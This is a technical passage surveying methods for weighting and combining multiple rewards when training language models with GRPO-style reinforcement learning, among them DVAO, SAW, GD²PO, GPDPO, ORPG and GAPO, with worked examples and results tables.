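Policies learn different rewards at different speeds. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call tools. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until about then. A developer could have guessed the opposite order, because correct formatting looks like the easier task. With fixed weights, a reward keeps its full weight even when the policy already earns it on most responses.

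Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, add a geometric argument. A fixed weighted sum cannot reach points where the Pareto front bends inwards, which they call its non-convex part. Suppose a model could end up as any of three policies, and the two weights add up to 1:

| Policy | Accuracy | Share of brief answers | Sum, accuracy weight 0.4 | Sum, accuracy weight 0.6 | Sum, accuracy weight 0.8 |
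|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

None of the three dominates another, but Q never has the highest weighted sum. P's sum is higher than Q's when the accuracy weight is above 0.5, and R's is higher than Q's when that weight is below 0.67.

A policy can get around this by answering like P half the time and like R the other half, which averages 0.65 and 0.55 on the two rewards and dominates Q. The problem therefore arises only when the model or the training procedure cannot produce such a mixture. Even then, changing the weights doesn't guarantee reaching Q. If the weights settle, training moves toward a maximum of the weighted sum at their final values, and no choice of weights makes Q the maximum. The different learning speeds are the better reason to change weights during training.

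### DVAO

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, object both to adding the rewards first and to adding separately normalised rewards. Their objection to the first is that it makes the advantages too large. GRPO's squared advantages always average 1 within a group. If the weights add up to 1 and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$, the average for separately normalised rewards is

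$$1 - 2\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\,(1 - \rho_{kl}),$$

which is one half for two uncorrelated rewards with equal weights. Jiang and colleagues infer that adding the rewards first makes training less stable. But GRPO's squared advantages also average 1 with a single reward, and a lower learning rate would reduce the updates too. Their objection to separate normalisation is that it uses fixed weights and ignores how the rewards vary together.

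DVAO normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, but multiplies each weight by that reward's standard deviation in the group:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}, \qquad \hat A_i = \sum_k \tilde w_k\, z_{k,i}$$

The weights always add up to 1, and the trainer recomputes them for every prompt. Since $\sigma_k z_{k,i}$ is just $r_{k,i} - \bar r_k$, the standard deviations cancel in the numerator:

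$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l} = \frac{\sigma}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}\;\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. DVAO's advantage is therefore GRPO's advantage on the summed reward, multiplied by one number for the whole group. Normalising each reward separately removes the influence of its spread. Within a prompt, DVAO fully restores that influence and ranks the responses exactly as GRPO does.

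The multiplier is never above 1, because the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations. It follows, as Jiang and colleagues prove, that no response has an advantage larger in magnitude under DVAO than under GRPO. The two advantages are equal only when the rewards are perfectly correlated. When rewards conflict, DVAO shrinks the update, whereas GRPO enlarges it. DVAO also avoids GRPO's problem with rewards that nearly cancel, because DVAO's denominator is close to zero only if every reward is nearly constant.

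DVAO does not solve the problem that led to GDPO. If one of two answers earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as when the better answer earns only one reward.

Jiang and colleagues also differentiate the advantage with respect to a single reward and find a term that involves all the other rewards, which they call cross-objective regularisation. But the policy gradient treats advantages as constants, so this derivative is not part of the update. It shows only how a different score would have changed the advantage. The derivative of GRPO's advantage, computed on the summed reward, has a similar term.

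In the four-answer example, equal weights become 0.84 for helpfulness and 0.16 for safety. Jiang and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the last column uses helpfulness divided by 10, which changes the weights to 0.34 for helpfulness and 0.66 for safety.

| Answer | GRPO | MO-GRPO | DVAO | DVAO, helpfulness out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.17 | −0.39 | +0.84 | −0.69 |
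| B | +0.65 | +1.02 | +0.47 | +0.53 |
| C | −0.39 | +0.13 | −0.28 | +0.23 |
| D | −1.43 | −0.76 | −1.03 | −0.08 |

On the original scales, DVAO reinforces the toxic-gas answer most. After rescaling, A comes last and D is almost neutral, which is arguably the best outcome so far. The improvement comes from the rescaling rather than from DVAO, because GRPO would rank the answers in the same order after the same change.

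### DVAO's results

Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 17,000 maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They also trained two Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with rewards for correctness and format. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then the share of responses that met the length limit or followed the required format, both in per cent.

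| Method | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Tools, 3B | Tools, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 / 90.4 | 33.3 / 94.3 | 36.1 / 5.7 | 47.8 / 0 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward only | 39.9 / 77.8 | 52.6 / 63.5 | 36.6 / 5.6 | 52.3 / 0 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 39.0 / 96.4 | 46.3 / 98.7 | 51.0 / 60.5 | 58.4 / 76.4 |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8 / 96.2 | 45.4 / 98.8 | 53.5 / 64.7 | 44.3 / 68.0 |
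| GDPO | 13.4 / 97.8 | 14.7 / 100 | 52.7 / 65.9 | 60.1 / 68.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 / 99.9 | 47.5 / 99.9 | 56.7 / 76.7 | 63.0 / 79.2 |

DVAO was the most accurate of the methods that used both rewards, beating GRPO trained on the summed rewards by 1.2 to 5.6 points. Jiang and colleagues also tried five weightings between 0.1 and 0.9 on two of the models, and DVAO again offered the best trade-offs. Since DVAO and GRPO rank responses identically, any real gain must come from changing the size of each prompt's update. CorrGRPO, which also changes only that size, beat GRPO and GDPO on coding. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so chance may explain the smaller gaps.

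GDPO's maths scores look like they came from failed runs. They are far below those of the untrained models, yet GDPO differs from the method in the row above only in dividing all the advantages in a batch by one number. When the responses within most groups receive the same rewards, that number is small and the advantages in the other groups become very large, which may have destabilised training. The result is therefore weak evidence against separate normalisation.

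The methods ranked differently in an outside test, where DVAO again beat GRPO but scored lower than GDPO. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and length. On four maths benchmarks, GRPO averaged 33.2%, DVAO 40.0% and GDPO 42.6%, with standard deviations across runs of 0.7 to 2.2 points.

### When variance is a good signal

Jiang and colleagues treat high variance as a sign that there is something to learn. This is reasonable for a reliable verifier that returns 1 or 0, because any variation within a group then reflects a real difference between responses. But at a success rate of $p$ the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is the same at 5% and 95%, so it doesn't show whether the policy has barely begun to learn a reward or has nearly mastered it.

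With a learned scorer, the variance also includes the scorer's errors. In the artificial problem that Ichihara and colleagues used to test MO-GRPO, DVAO would give about 90% of the weight to the noisiest of the three rewards. DVAO also would not have helped with their faulty Japanese readability score, which varied more than the other reward.

A developer can estimate the random noise in a reward by scoring the same response several times, since any variation then comes from the scorer. Repeated scoring does not reveal a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that DVAO may increase the weight of a noisy reward, and that groups of four or fewer responses may give poor estimates of the variance.

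### Weights from hypervolume

Lu and colleagues propose two methods, one for developers who have weights in mind and one for those who don't. The first uses hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies dominates. With two objectives, each policy defines a rectangle between a fixed reference point and its scores, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. For policies P and R above, with the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolume is $0.18 + 0.36 - 0.08 = 0.46$. Adding Q raises it to 0.52, so Q counts as an improvement even though no weighted sum would select it.

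After each training step, the trainer tests the policy on held-out problems and computes $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$, the hypervolume it adds to the best earlier checkpoints. The next step multiplies every reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}).$$

The multiplier is 0.5 if the new checkpoint adds nothing and about 0.59 if it adds 0.06, as Q does. It scales all the rewards equally, so the trade-off between them never changes. With RLOO, it acts like a larger step after a good checkpoint. With GRPO, it should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor.

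Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The clarity reward checks for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". They compared their hypervolume method with fixed weights under three algorithms and three sets of weights, averaging each score over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front. Their method was better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. In one of these, which used GRPO, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average response shortened from 701 tokens to 619. If their GRPO includes the usual division, differences of this size can arise by chance, and the other results are weak evidence too.

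### Weights from gradients

The second method does change the trade-off. At each step, it computes a separate gradient $\nabla J_k$ for each objective and measures how well it agrees with the sum of all of them:

$$I_k = \Big\langle \nabla J_k,\; \sum_l \nabla J_l \Big\rangle, \qquad w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}{\sum_l w_l\, e^{\eta I_l/\mu}}$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. The rule comes from finding the weights that would make the next step improve the unweighted sum of the objectives most. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others.

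Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) for accuracy, (0.8, 0) for clarity and (0, 0.5) for conciseness. Their sum is (1.8, 0.5), so the three values of $I_k$ are 1.8, 1.44 and 0.25. Starting from equal weights with $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, one step changes the weights to 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. Conciseness loses weight because its gradient is small and improving it does not help the other two. A gradient can also be small because the policy almost never succeeds, so weighting by $I_k$, like weighting by variance, can give too little weight to an objective that is still too hard.

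In the real run, the weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to the weight on accuracy. The cells below give accuracy (%), average tokens per response and clarity (%).

| Algorithm | Fixed, favouring accuracy | Fixed, equal | Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6 / 831 / 94.8 | 83.0 / 861 / 96.0 | 83.5 / 842 / 95.0 | 83.6 / 650 / 98.0 |
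| REINFORCE | 76.4 / 1,375 / 83.0 | 76.0 / 1,336 / 85.0 | 75.5 / 1,361 / 82.5 | 80.2 / 1,202 / 86.8 |
| RLOO | 81.5 / 1,100 / 90.5 | 82.0 / 847 / 93.7 | 83.0 / 824 / 94.0 | 82.0 / 701 / 98.0 |

The gradient-based weights produced the shortest and clearest responses under all three algorithms, but clearly raised accuracy under only one. Responses became shorter even though the weight on conciseness fell, and Lu and colleagues don't isolate the cause. They also report limited gains on two other 8-billion-parameter models, for which shorter responses meant lower accuracy.

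The method is slow because each objective needs its own backward pass. He and colleagues measured 344 seconds per training step on a 3-billion-parameter model with two rewards, compared with 119 seconds for ordinary GRPO.

### SAW and saturation

SAW needs only the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward over the whole batch. Their ratio is the coefficient of variation, and each reward's weight is its share of the total:

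$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

The trainer can apply these weights to the raw rewards before GRPO or to the normalised rewards in GDPO. SAW uses only the current batch and, despite its name, has no schedule of training stages.

For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate $p$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which keeps falling as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues use a more direct measure in their own method, SA-MRPO, which multiplies each weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the batch average of reward $k$ as a fraction of that reward's possible range. The table compares the factors the three methods apply to a normalised reward, before any rescaling, with $\gamma = 0.75$.

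| Success rate | DVAO | SAW | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 4.36 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

SAW gives a reward with a 5% success rate nineteen times the weight of one with a 95% success rate, while DVAO weights them equally. If every prompt had the same success rates and the groups were large, SAW's factor would change GDPO's gradient for each reward from $\nabla p_k/\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$ to $\nabla p_k / p_k$, which is the gradient of $\ln p_k$. Training would then maximise the product of the success rates, so going from 5% to 10% on one reward would count as much as going from 50% to 100% on another.

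If the four answers about the drain were the whole batch, the coefficients would be 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.58 for safety, so safety would get 1.29 times the weight of helpfulness. With these weights, A would still receive the strongest reinforcement under GRPO, but it would come last under GDPO, at −0.78 before the batch step, with D at −0.52. The coefficient also depends on where a scale starts. Adding 10 points to every helpfulness score would cut its coefficient from 0.45 to 0.15, even though the differences between the answers would stay the same. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters most for reward models whose scores have no natural zero.

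The gains reported for SAW were small. On tool calling, it raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points across two models with both GRPO and GDPO, and added at most 3% to the time per step. On summaries scored out of 20, it raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.80 and GDPO's from 18.80 to 19.07. The same AI judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, so the improvement in summaries may not hold under a different judge.

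Other researchers found mixed results. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three rewards to train models to write database queries. Adding SAW to GDPO lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% on a 3-billion-parameter model but raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% on a 7-billion-parameter one. In Wang and colleagues' maths comparison, SAW scored 47.4% and SA-MRPO 49.9%, compared with 42.6% for GDPO. The untrained model scored 47.8%, but its responses were more than twice as long.

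### What the policy was trained for

Changing the weights during training makes it harder to say which objective the policy was trained on. With a fixed weighted sum and no division by the standard deviation, developers can state exactly how much helpfulness one point of safety offsets. SAW recomputes this trade-off in every batch. He et al. let developers multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but the trade-off still changes with the policy's performance. The gradient rule from Lu et al. is meant to optimize the unweighted sum of the rewards, whatever the starting weights.

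DVAO keeps the developer's chosen trade-off between rewards within each prompt, but the weight of each prompt depends on all its rewards. With a single reward of 0 or 1 and large groups, its update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt, as GRPO's does. With two or more such rewards, DVAO's update is not the gradient of any function of the success rates, because a gradient's cross-derivatives must be equal and those of DVAO's update are not.

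SAW and SA-MRPO were more accurate than GDPO in Wang and colleagues' test, but their responses were also longer, averaging about 855 tokens against 487. Some of their lead in accuracy probably comes from putting less weight on brevity, which a developer could also do by giving brevity a smaller fixed weight. SA-MRPO also measures the distance to a reward's nominal maximum, so a reward keeps its weight even when the policy cannot improve it further.

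Reducing the weight of a nearly mastered reward is riskier for safety than for format. If 95% of answers are safe, SAW gives safety less than a quarter of the weight of a reward earned half the time, even though the unsafe 5% may matter most. The weight rises again only after safety gets worse. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses five rewards to train a system that suggests follow-up edits to images, but changes only the weights on length and diversity during training.

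## GD²PO, GPDPO and ORPG, which handle conflicting rewards

Rewards conflict when a response is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. The response's normalised scores then have opposite signs, so they partly or fully cancel when added. Changing the weights does not remove these conflicts. GD²PO (group-dynamic reward-decoupled policy optimisation, June 2026) drops responses with conflicting rewards from the update. GPDPO (group Pareto-dominance policy optimisation, October 2026) also drops them, but then compares them with other responses in pairs. ORPG (objective-wise reconciled policy gradient, September 2026) computes a separate gradient for each reward and changes how the gradients combine. All three methods work without a critic.

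### The sign test in GD²PO

Three of the four answers about the drain have conflicting rewards. A is above average on helpfulness and below average on safety, while C and D are below average on helpfulness and above average on safety. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds them. C's normalised scores of −0.45 for helpfulness and +0.58 for safety add up to only +0.13, so GDPO makes little use of C.

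Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, regard this cancellation as wasted training signal. Their method starts from the normalised scores $z_{k,i}$ and gives every conflicting response an advantage of zero:

$$\hat A_i = \kappa\,\delta_i \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 0 if any two of response $i$'s normalised scores have opposite signs, and 1 otherwise. A score exactly at the average does not conflict with any other. The factor $\kappa$ is the share of responses in the group with $\delta_i = 1$.

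A softer version keeps a response if enough of its signal survives the addition:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i}\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k\, z_{k,i}\right|} > \tau$$

The ratio is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Liu and colleagues mostly set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.5 or 0.8.

| Answer | Helpfulness, normalised | Safety, normalised | Sum | Share surviving | Sum after the sign test |
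|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | −1.73 | −0.39 | 0.13 | 0 |
| B | +0.45 | +0.58 | +1.02 | 1.00 | +1.02 |
| C | −0.45 | +0.58 | +0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| D | −1.34 | +0.58 | −0.76 | 0.40 | 0 |

Only B passes the sign test, and only B passes the softer test at either of its usual thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, the softer test would also keep D, and training would make D less likely. The toxic-gas answer would still get no training signal.

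One answer in four passes, so $\kappa$ reduces B's advantage to a quarter. Liu and colleagues justify this factor by showing that an update based on few responses is less reliable. But the dropped responses already count as zeros in the group's average, which scales the update by $\kappa$. Multiplying by $\kappa$ again makes the update proportional to $\kappa^2$, so prompts on which helpful answers tend to be unsafe have the least influence on training.

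Cancellation probably doesn't waste anything. The policy gradient has one multiplier per response, so training cannot make C both more likely for being safe and less likely for being unhelpful. If C is about average by the developer's own weights, a small advantage is correct. A better argument for dropping C is that its total advantage is a small difference between two larger numbers, each estimated from only a few responses, so even its sign may be wrong.

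Filtering also changes the effect of batch normalisation. The advantages in a group sum to zero in GDPO but not after filtering, so subtracting the average over the remaining responses shifts all of their advantages. If most of the remaining responses in a batch are good, a response that is slightly above average on every reward can end up with a negative advantage.

### GD²PO's results

Liu and colleagues trained three models to call software tools and tested them on API-Bank, a set of conversations in which the model must choose the next call. The first setup rewarded correct calls and length, and the second added a reward for format. Unusually, the length reward favoured longer reasoning, up to 512 words. The table gives the percentage of correct calls, averaged over five runs.

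| Rewards | Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, sign test | GD²PO, softer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.46 | 50.89 | 52.96 | 52.36 |
| Two | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.24 | 61.57 | 62.88 | 62.35 |
| Two | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.05 | 55.44 | 58.79 | 58.79 |
| Three | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.77 | 55.34 | 54.47 | 56.01 |
| Three | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.37 | 60.50 | 60.80 | 60.97 |
| Three | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.92 | 60.70 | 61.37 | 62.75 |

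The softer test beat GRPO and GDPO in all six rows, and the sign test beat them in five. The leads are at most about two points, while the standard deviations across runs range from 1.0 to 8.0 points, so the consistency across rows is better evidence than any single row. The sign test did relatively worse with three rewards, as expected, because fewer responses pass it as rewards are added. If $K$ rewards were independent and each response were equally likely to be above or below average on each, a share $2^{1-K}$ of responses would pass, or one in four with three rewards and one in 64 with seven.

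On helpfulness and safety, the sign test raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from GDPO's 5.600 to 5.703. The reward models used in training also scored the results. Sampling eight responses per prompt instead of four raised GDPO to 5.698 and GD²PO to 5.722, which removed most of the sign test's advantage. This fits the idea that the sign test mainly compensates for noisy estimates in small groups.

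Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a model can still learn from responses whose rewards conflict. Using the 3-billion-parameter model and two rewards, they ranked each prompt's responses by the share of signal that remained and trained on only half of them. Training on the less conflicted half gave 61.84% correct calls, compared with 61.57% for GDPO on all responses. Training on the more conflicted half gave 60.67%, 0.9 percentage points below GDPO.

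### What the sign test discards

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, tested how much the filter's decisions depend on group size. They sampled four responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-1.7B partway through GD²PO training. They then added 60 more responses to each group, keeping the original four and their rewards fixed. Enlarging the groups from 4 to 64 responses changed 16.19% of the filter's decisions with two rewards and 27.09% with three.

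The reason is that the test compares a response with the group's average, which depends on what else the policy wrote. Suppose the policy had written a fifth answer about the drain that was safe but useless, with scores of (0, 1). The average helpfulness would fall from 5 to 4. C would then be exactly average on helpfulness and above average on safety, so it would pass and be reinforced instead of discarded.

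Every method that subtracts a group average has some of this sensitivity. GRPO's advantages would change too, but gradually, whereas the filter either keeps a response or drops it. Larger groups reduce the sensitivity. In a test with two rewards, Xu and colleagues replaced the other responses in a group while keeping its size fixed, which changed 9.15% of decisions in groups of four and 5.43% in groups of 64.

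Over 200 training steps, the filter dropped about 9% of all responses with two rewards and about 14% with three. With two rewards, 23.22% of the dropped responses matched the correct tool calls exactly, and with three, 27.33% did. A response dominates another if it is no worse on any reward and better on at least one. With two rewards, 88.42% of the dropped responses either dominated another response in their group or were dominated by one, and with three, 86.67% did.

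### GPDPO's pairwise loss

GPDPO keeps GD²PO's filter and adds a second loss that uses these relations. It lists every pair in which one response dominates the other and the filter dropped at least one of the two. For each response it then measures how far training has changed the response's probability since the policy wrote it:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

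If $y_w$ dominates $y_l$, the pair's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - u(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. Reducing the loss makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Responses that passed the filter serve as fixed points of comparison, so this loss does not change them directly. The trainer averages the loss over all pairs in the batch, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to GD²PO's loss.

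In the four-answer example, GPDPO recovers three pairs: B over C, B over D and C over D. At the start of each training round every $u$ is zero, so each pair pushes with the same strength, however large the difference in reward. C gets one push upwards for dominating D and an equal push downwards because B dominates it, so the two cancel. D gets two pushes downwards. B still gains from GD²PO's loss, and A appears in no pair.

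Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on the same tool-calling task. The table gives the percentage of correct calls on API-Bank.

| Rewards | Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.47 | 60.97 | 62.48 | 64.99 |
| Two | Qwen3-4B | 64.82 | 65.49 | 64.66 | 66.00 |
| Three | Qwen3-1.7B | 59.80 | 61.14 | 62.48 | 63.32 |
| Three | Qwen3-4B | 64.15 | 62.31 | 63.32 | 65.33 |

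GPDPO scored highest every time, but each score comes from one evaluation of one run on 597 questions. Its largest lead over GD²PO, 2.51 points, amounts to fifteen questions. GD²PO scored below GRPO on the larger model in both setups.

A variant that ordered the pairs by total reward instead of dominance scored 61.81% with the smaller model and two rewards, which suggests the choice of pairs matters. However, in about 56% of the recovered pairs, the two responses were equally correct and differed only in length. Because every pair has the same weight, much of the extra loss trained the policy to write longer reasoning.

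### The unsafe answer

Neither GD²PO nor GPDPO gives A, the toxic-gas answer, a signal of its own. GD²PO's sign test drops it because it is more helpful than average, and GPDPO includes it in no pair because no other answer is as helpful. Separate normalisation alone would have given it an advantage of −0.39. GPDPO does directly discourage D, the safe but unhelpful answer.

A may still become less likely, because reinforcing B takes probability from other responses. But if A and B share most of their text, reinforcing B could make A more likely too. The effect also requires the policy to have written B. If the group contained only A, C and D, all three would conflict, GD²PO would skip the prompt, and GPDPO would learn only that C is better than D.

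Raising the weight on safety does not fix this. With a safety weight of 3, separate normalisation gives A an advantage of −3.85, the largest in the group by magnitude, but the sign test still sets it to zero because positive weights cannot change the signs. Dominance does not depend on the weights either. GD²PO's softer test does, and it keeps A's negative advantage once the safety weight exceeds 2.3 at a threshold of 0.5, or about 7 at a threshold of 0.8.

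In general, GPDPO directly lowers the probability of a dropped unsafe response only if another response in its group dominates it. This is least likely for dangerous requests, because a full answer often scores highest on helpfulness. Xu and colleagues tested GPDPO only on tool calling, where being wrong does not usually earn a call a high score on another reward. For safety, a developer would need to exempt safety failures from the filter or use a rule that ranks safety first.

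### Combining gradients

A trainer can also handle conflicting rewards in parameter space, by computing one gradient for each reward, $g_1$ and $g_2$, from the whole batch. Apart from clipping, adding these gradients gives the same update as adding the advantages first, so separate gradients help only if the trainer combines them in another way.

A small step along a direction $d$ changes objective $k$ in proportion to the inner product of $d$ and $g_k$. Two gradients conflict if their own inner product is negative, because following one then makes the other objective worse. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, a method from 2012, looks for a direction that improves every objective. It finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

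$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

If the shortest vector is zero, no small step improves all the objectives. Otherwise, a small step along the vector improves all of them, and every objective with a positive weight improves by the same amount. The smallest gradient dominates the result, though, and a gradient is often small because its objective is already close to its best value.

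*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAPO, which divides each gradient by its length before solving this problem. Objectives with larger gradients then improve more. With two rewards, the rescaled gradients have equal length, so their shortest weighted average is always the midpoint, and GAPO adds the two directions with equal weight. Solving the minimisation matters only with three or more rewards, or in a variant that divides by the squared length.

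ORPG, from Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, treats conflicting and compatible gradients differently. For conflicting gradients it uses projection, a technique from 2020 that removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$d = \Big(g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2\Big) + \Big(g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1\Big)$$

If one objective has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient alone and projects only the other one. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety:

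| Rule | Update | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.44 | +0.21 |
| ORPG, equal standing | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1 |
| ORPG, safety first | (0.5, 2.5) | +1.5 | +2 |

The learning rate can rescale any of these updates, so the signs and ratio of the two changes matter more than their size. The plain sum makes safety worse, while all the other rules improve both objectives.

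When the gradients are compatible, ORPG moderately strengthens the smaller one. Let $n_k$ be the length of gradient $k$, $u_k$ its direction, $c$ the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and $s$ their sum. With the default settings,

$$v = \sqrt{n_1}\,u_1 + \sqrt{n_2}\,u_2, \qquad z = \Big(1 - \frac{c}{4}\Big)s + \frac{c}{4}\,\|s\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad d = \|s\|\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

If one gradient is nine times as long as the other and they are 60 degrees apart, this changes the ratio of their contributions from 9 to about 7.4.

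### What the gradient methods cost and achieve

Each reward needs its own backward pass, and the trainer must store the resulting gradient, as with Lu and colleagues' gradient-based weights. ORPG does this for the whole model. The ORPG maths run took 789 seconds per step on eight H200 GPUs, including 474 seconds to update the policy, but Fang and colleagues give no time for ordinary GRPO on the same machines. GAPO saves memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer, so its guarantee of improving every objective does not cover the other layers. Li and colleagues built GAPO on PPO, so their training also needed a critic, although GAPO's rule does not require one.

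On Mistral-7B, GAPO raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 7.48 and harmlessness from 1.78 to 7.92, as scored by the same models that supplied the training rewards. Multiple-gradient descent without GAPO's rescaling reached 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness. Training on harmlessness alone raised that score to 13.05 but lowered helpfulness to −7.21, because the model refused most prompts. GAPO increased the share of harmless responses from 69% to 84%.

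A variant of GAPO with adjustable weights did better than PPO trained on a weighted sum of the rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6. PPO did slightly better when the weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

ORPG's experiments started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the results are averages over three runs. In the maths experiments, correctness had priority over a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens.

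| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 | 60.69 | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 | 59.35 | 1,392 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 | 6.458 | 60.26 | 1,456 |
| ORPG's rewards, plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 | 66.04 | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 | 66.66 | 2,554 |

The untrained model solved 65.52% of the maths problems with 3,165 tokens per response, so only the last two methods shortened responses without losing accuracy. Most of this success comes from how ORPG treats length, rather than how it combines gradients. ORPG compares the lengths of correct responses only with one another and gives wrong responses no length signal. With that change, simply adding the gradients achieved about nine tenths of ORPG's lead over GRPO.

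On helpfulness and harmlessness, the rule for compatible gradients accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows. This gain needs to be replicated for two reasons. It is surprisingly large for a rule that, with the default settings, never turns the update by more than about 1.2 degrees, although small changes can add up over hundreds of updates. The standard deviation of ORPG's average helpfulness across runs is also oddly small at 0.0004, far below what separately trained models usually show, while for the plain sum it is 0.073.

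Fang and colleagues' measurements also bear on GD²PO's premise. With the plain sum, the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients did not conflict in any update during training. Liu and colleagues, using prompts from the same source, found that individual responses kept conflicting throughout training on this task. Many responses can therefore conflict while the average update still improves both objectives.

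### Separate rewards for separate parts

Some conflicts disappear if each reward applies only to the text that determines it. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) trains models to solve a maths problem and then state how confident they are in the answer. The solution's tokens get an advantage based on correctness, and the confidence report's tokens get one based on how accurate the stated confidence is. The method has no critic, and it averages the loss within each block, the solution or the report, so a short report counts as much as a long solution.

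The report's reward is $-(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Comparing this reward across the whole group would be unfair, because reports on correct solutions tend to score higher. Suppose two correct solutions have stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.49 and −0.25, with a mean of −0.20. Both reports on wrong solutions would get negative advantages, even the more cautious report of 0.5.

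Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare confidence reports on correct solutions only with each other, and do the same for wrong ones. The report of 0.5 then gets an advantage of +0.12 and the report of 0.7 gets −0.12. This baseline is valid because the solution is already right or wrong before the model writes its confidence. They also sampled 32 confidence reports for each of a set of fixed solutions to estimate the true advantages, and this baseline came closest to those estimates. The method needs several correct and several wrong responses in a group. If only one solution is correct, its report equals its own baseline and gets no signal.

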